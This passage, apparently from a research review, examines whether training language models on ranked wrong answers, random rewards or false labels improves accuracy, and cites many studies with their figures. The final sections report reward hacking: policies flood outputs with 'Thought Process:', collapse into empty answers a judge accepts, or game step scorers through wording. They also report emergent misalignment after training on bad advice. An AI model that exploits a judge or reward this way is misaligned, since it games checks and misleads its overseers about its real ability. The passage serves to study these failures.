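| Biographies | 0.53 → 0.67 | 2.7% → 8.0% | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.31 → 0.34 | 66.9% → 68.3% | 0.05 → 0.05 |

Over the four tasks, closeness rose by an average of 0.074 and accuracy by 0.045, while calibration error fell by 0.044. Closeness improved in all 32 results and accuracy in 30, which is more consistent than expected from chance.

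The biography result is weaker evidence than it looks. A biography counted as correct if more than 90 percent of its claims had support, so the same score measured both accuracy and closeness to correct. That score ignores omissions, so Llama could have raised it by writing vaguer biographies. The gain on shortest routes, which have a definite right answer, is the most impressive of the four.

Yao and colleagues also tested the trained models on related tasks. When models trained to find shortest routes answered questions about the maximum flow through a network, the average closeness of their wrong answers to the truth rose from 0.11 to 0.30, but accuracy rose only from 6.9 to 8.1 percent. On a second commonsense test, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

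Training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer usually improves accuracy more than training on pairs of wrong answers. On the three tasks other than biographies, right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by up to 0.134 on average, compared with about 0.064 for the best wrong-over-wrong method. The difference was largest on the fill-in task, where accuracy reached 80.5 percent with right-over-wrong pairs and at most 62.7 percent with wrong-over-wrong pairs. On the shortest-route task, however, the best wrong-over-wrong run reached 30.3 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for the best run on right-over-wrong pairs alone. An equal mixture of the two kinds of pair gave the best calibration.

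Accuracy fell in seven of eight runs on medical and college science questions, for which the researchers had no closeness formula. They also replaced DPO with four other preference methods on the shortest-route task. SimPO collapsed in all six set-ups and IPO in four. The remaining two left the model worse than before training. The researchers had not tuned the settings for these methods, so these poor results may be due more to the settings than to wrong-over-wrong pairs.

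### Did the ranking cause the gains?

If Llama improved because it learned which answers were less wrong, more accurate labels should have helped it more. Label accuracy was weakly related to gains in closeness, and clearly related on biographies, but it was not significantly related to gains in accuracy or calibration.

On the shortest-route task, less accurate labels led to higher accuracy. When the answers came from all three models, training on the formula's labels, which match the reference ranking by definition, brought accuracy to 22.6 percent. Training on GPT-4o's scores, which agreed with the formula on only about two thirds of the pairs, brought it to 30.3 percent. With Llama's own answers, the figures were 18.2 percent for the formula's labels and 29.2 percent for GPT-4o's scores.

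The difference has several possible explanations. GPT-4o's labels in these runs covered only the pairs with the widest gaps, which may be more instructive. GPT-4o also read the working, so it could favour sound reasoning that ended in a poor route, while the formula depends only on the route's length. The difference may also be partly luck, because each combination had a single training run and the test set had about 38 questions, so 7.7 percentage points is about three questions.

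GPT-4o was much stronger than Llama, the model trained on its labels, so Llama may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences about reasoning. That can't explain all of the improvement, because labels from the formulas also raised accuracy, by about 0.045 averaged over the tasks. But the formulas need the correct answer, or a trusted reference or model as a substitute. Neither result shows that a model can improve by ranking its own errors on questions that nobody can answer.

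The experiment also used the answer key to remove correct answers from the pairs, which guaranteed that training never pushed down the correct answer's probability. Each fill-in question had four options, three of them false. DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely, and if all three false options lose probability, the correct one must gain it. Accuracy could then rise regardless of which answer in each pair was labeled better. Without a key, the correct answer would appear in some pairs, and the judge would sometimes reject it by mistake.

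Training on the same pairs with random labels would test this explanation, but none of the four kinds of label was random. The closest experiment to such a control is in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which describes training Nemotron-8B with DPO on mathematics answers written by a smaller model. The pairs covered all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers, including pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one. Training on each combination improved the model's performance on mathematics problems similar to those in the training data.

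| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

In another comparison in the same paper, wrong-over-wrong pairs did worst, 1.1 points behind correct-over-incorrect pairs. The differences are small in both comparisons. The paper suggests that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate good solutions. That fits the order in the table, but not the finding that rejecting correct answers also helped. Some of the benefit must come from something the pairs shared regardless of their labels, perhaps the style or format of the answers.

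*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives a more favourable theory. Suppose two weak teacher models answer the same questions, and a trainer always prefers the answers of the slightly better one. Training a student model on these preferences moves it towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so faults that the teachers share largely cancel out. The paper proves that, in a simple statistical model with many parameters, most pairs of teachers that differ in accuracy can improve a student this way, even one already better than both. In experiments with language models, a larger gap in quality between the teachers predicted larger gains, up to a point.

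The theory shows how labels on poor answers could teach something true, but it requires the preferred answers to be better on average in a way that carries over to new questions. A number that is close to correct only by luck isn't better in that way. The theory also covers teachers who are often right, so it is not specifically about pairs of false answers.

### Random and incorrect rewards

A set of reinforcement learning experiments made any gain from wrong answers harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a standard test.

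| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | The most common answer, on questions where it was false | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The third reward rewarded only false answers, yet it produced more than four fifths of the gain from correct labels. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that the false labels, many of which were close to the truth, may have rewarded largely sound reasoning. They also suggest that the labels may have acted like the format reward, since the model has to produce a readable answer to match any label.

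A coin toss produced nearly the same gain, even though it contains no information about closeness. Closeness is therefore needed to explain at most a small part of the 24.1 points. This weakens the first hypothesis, which would support wrong-over-wrong training.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it already did so in 65 percent of its solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right on 60.9 percent of the questions it answered this way and 28.0 percent of the others. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall accuracy of 49.4.) The share of solutions with code rose to about 90 percent or more under the format, incorrect and random rewards. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

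Code does not fully explain the gains from training on incorrect labels. When the researchers rewarded only answers that matched the false label and contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, though the gain on harder tests was smaller. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition.

Incorrect labels also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but Llama and OLMo models stayed roughly level or got worse under rewards unrelated to the truth. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on the AIME 2025 math competition, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than correct labels changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

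### Why would a coin toss help?

Some researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests the random reward and two given only for false answers, and attributes the results to contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that appear to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler problem that testing the original model with an unsuitable prompt makes its starting score too low, so any training seems to help.

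In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues instead emphasise that GRPO limits how far one update can change a word's probability, in proportion to its current probability. The probabilities of likely words can therefore change more than those of unlikely ones, so even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing tendencies. When the researchers removed the limit, some runs improved and others got worse by chance. They now say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any real increase in ability. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), other attempts to reproduce the effect found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

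In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that neither leaked tests nor the quality of the sampled answers can be the full explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of the model OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With one set of answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With another set, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The later version apparently had abilities it wasn't yet using, and almost any training could bring them out.

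Their results also show how misleading a single run can be. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, the best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent. Someone who had done only that run would have reported a huge benefit from random labels. This is less of a problem for Yao and colleagues, because most of their 32 results go in the same direction. But they had no random-label control, so we can't tell how much of their gain random labels would also have produced.

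### When false labels do harm

Training on false labels looks better than no training but usually worse than training on correct labels, and how much worse depends on the kind of falsehood.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) created false labels by randomly altering correct answers, adding or subtracting a number up to 10 and sometimes changing the sign. Training still worked well when 60 percent of the labels were false, but at 90 percent the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled question.

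False labels taken from the model's own mistakes seem to be worse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on such labels fell clearly behind models with clean labels, and showed signs of collapse on competition problems after 400 steps. Five variants of GRPO did no better than the original. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, put the loss at 9.0 points on MATH-500 when all the labels were supposed to be false. (In fact, 16.4 percent of them turned out to be correct.)

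This is likely because a policy hardly ever produces a randomly altered answer, so using one as the label usually has no effect. The policy makes certain mistakes all the time, and a label that matches one of them reinforces it. An altered answer may well be numerically closer to the correct answer than the policy's own mistake, but that makes little difference if the policy never produces it.

Gupta and Joshi's survey also helps to interpret the weak link between ranking quality and gains. They explain that if a checker's errors are random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

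1 − rate of false acceptances − rate of false rejections

For a judge that labels pairs, the corresponding factor is twice its accuracy minus 1. An agreement of 70.9 percent gives about 0.42, and 56.2 percent gives about 0.12. Random mistakes in a ranking should therefore slow learning down without reversing it. But by this calculation, Llama should have learned more than twice as fast from the formula's perfect labels as from GPT-4o's best ones, and the perfect labels gave no such advantage in accuracy. Either the mistakes in GPT-4o's best labels didn't matter much, or most of the improvement came from something other than the ranking.

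Models also differ in how much random reward error they tolerate. In one experiment that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent were reversed.

Training a model to imitate false answers can also make it misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes training OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. A judge found fewer than 5 percent of the model's replies to a set of test questions misaligned before training and more than 40 percent afterwards. The problem extended to questions unlike those in the training data. The same need not happen with wrong-over-wrong pairs, which may contain honest near misses instead of bad advice and which train the model to rank answers, not imitate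 them. But DPO can come close to imitating the preferred answers, so a trainer who uses such pairs would be wise to test for misalignment.

### Partial credit during reinforcement learning

Wrong-over-wrong pairs are usually collected once, before training. In reinforcement learning, an overseer can instead give partial credit to each new false answer.

Researchers have also found ways to train models on wrong answers without ranking them by how close they are to correct. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) weights wrong answers by the policy's confidence in them. Garg and colleagues cite a simpler method that penalises wrong answers and rewards nothing. This method improved the chance of finding a correct answer whether the model had one attempt or many, while rewarding only correct answers made the model's attempts less varied.

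Garg and colleagues' experiments with the CoRPO method test partial credit more directly, because they compare training that can reinforce the better wrong answers with training that cannot. Models trained on code did better on mathematics when training could not reinforce wrong answers. Reinforcing less wrong answers may therefore make it harder for a model to apply what it learns to other tasks.

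Partial credit can do much more damage when the policy learns to exploit the judge. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes several cases:

- A language model judge had a weakness for phrases that introduce reasoning. After training against it, 94 percent of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".
- In another experiment with a judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.
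- A model that scored individual reasoning steps rewarded their wording. When researchers rephrased the trained policy's answers, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared.
- A small policy trained on the scores of another step-scoring model fell from 71 to 31 percent on school mathematics problems.

These failures come from mistakes that the policy can find and repeat, which according to the survey are far more harmful than random ones. A judge of closeness is likely to make many such mistakes, since it must give credit to answers that it rates as false or probably false. Yao and colleagues' set-up largely avoided the problem because GPT-4o labelled all the pairs before training began, so Llama could not search for answers that GPT-4o overrated. A judge with 71 percent agreement on a fixed set of pairs could do considerably worse once a policy starts optimising against it.
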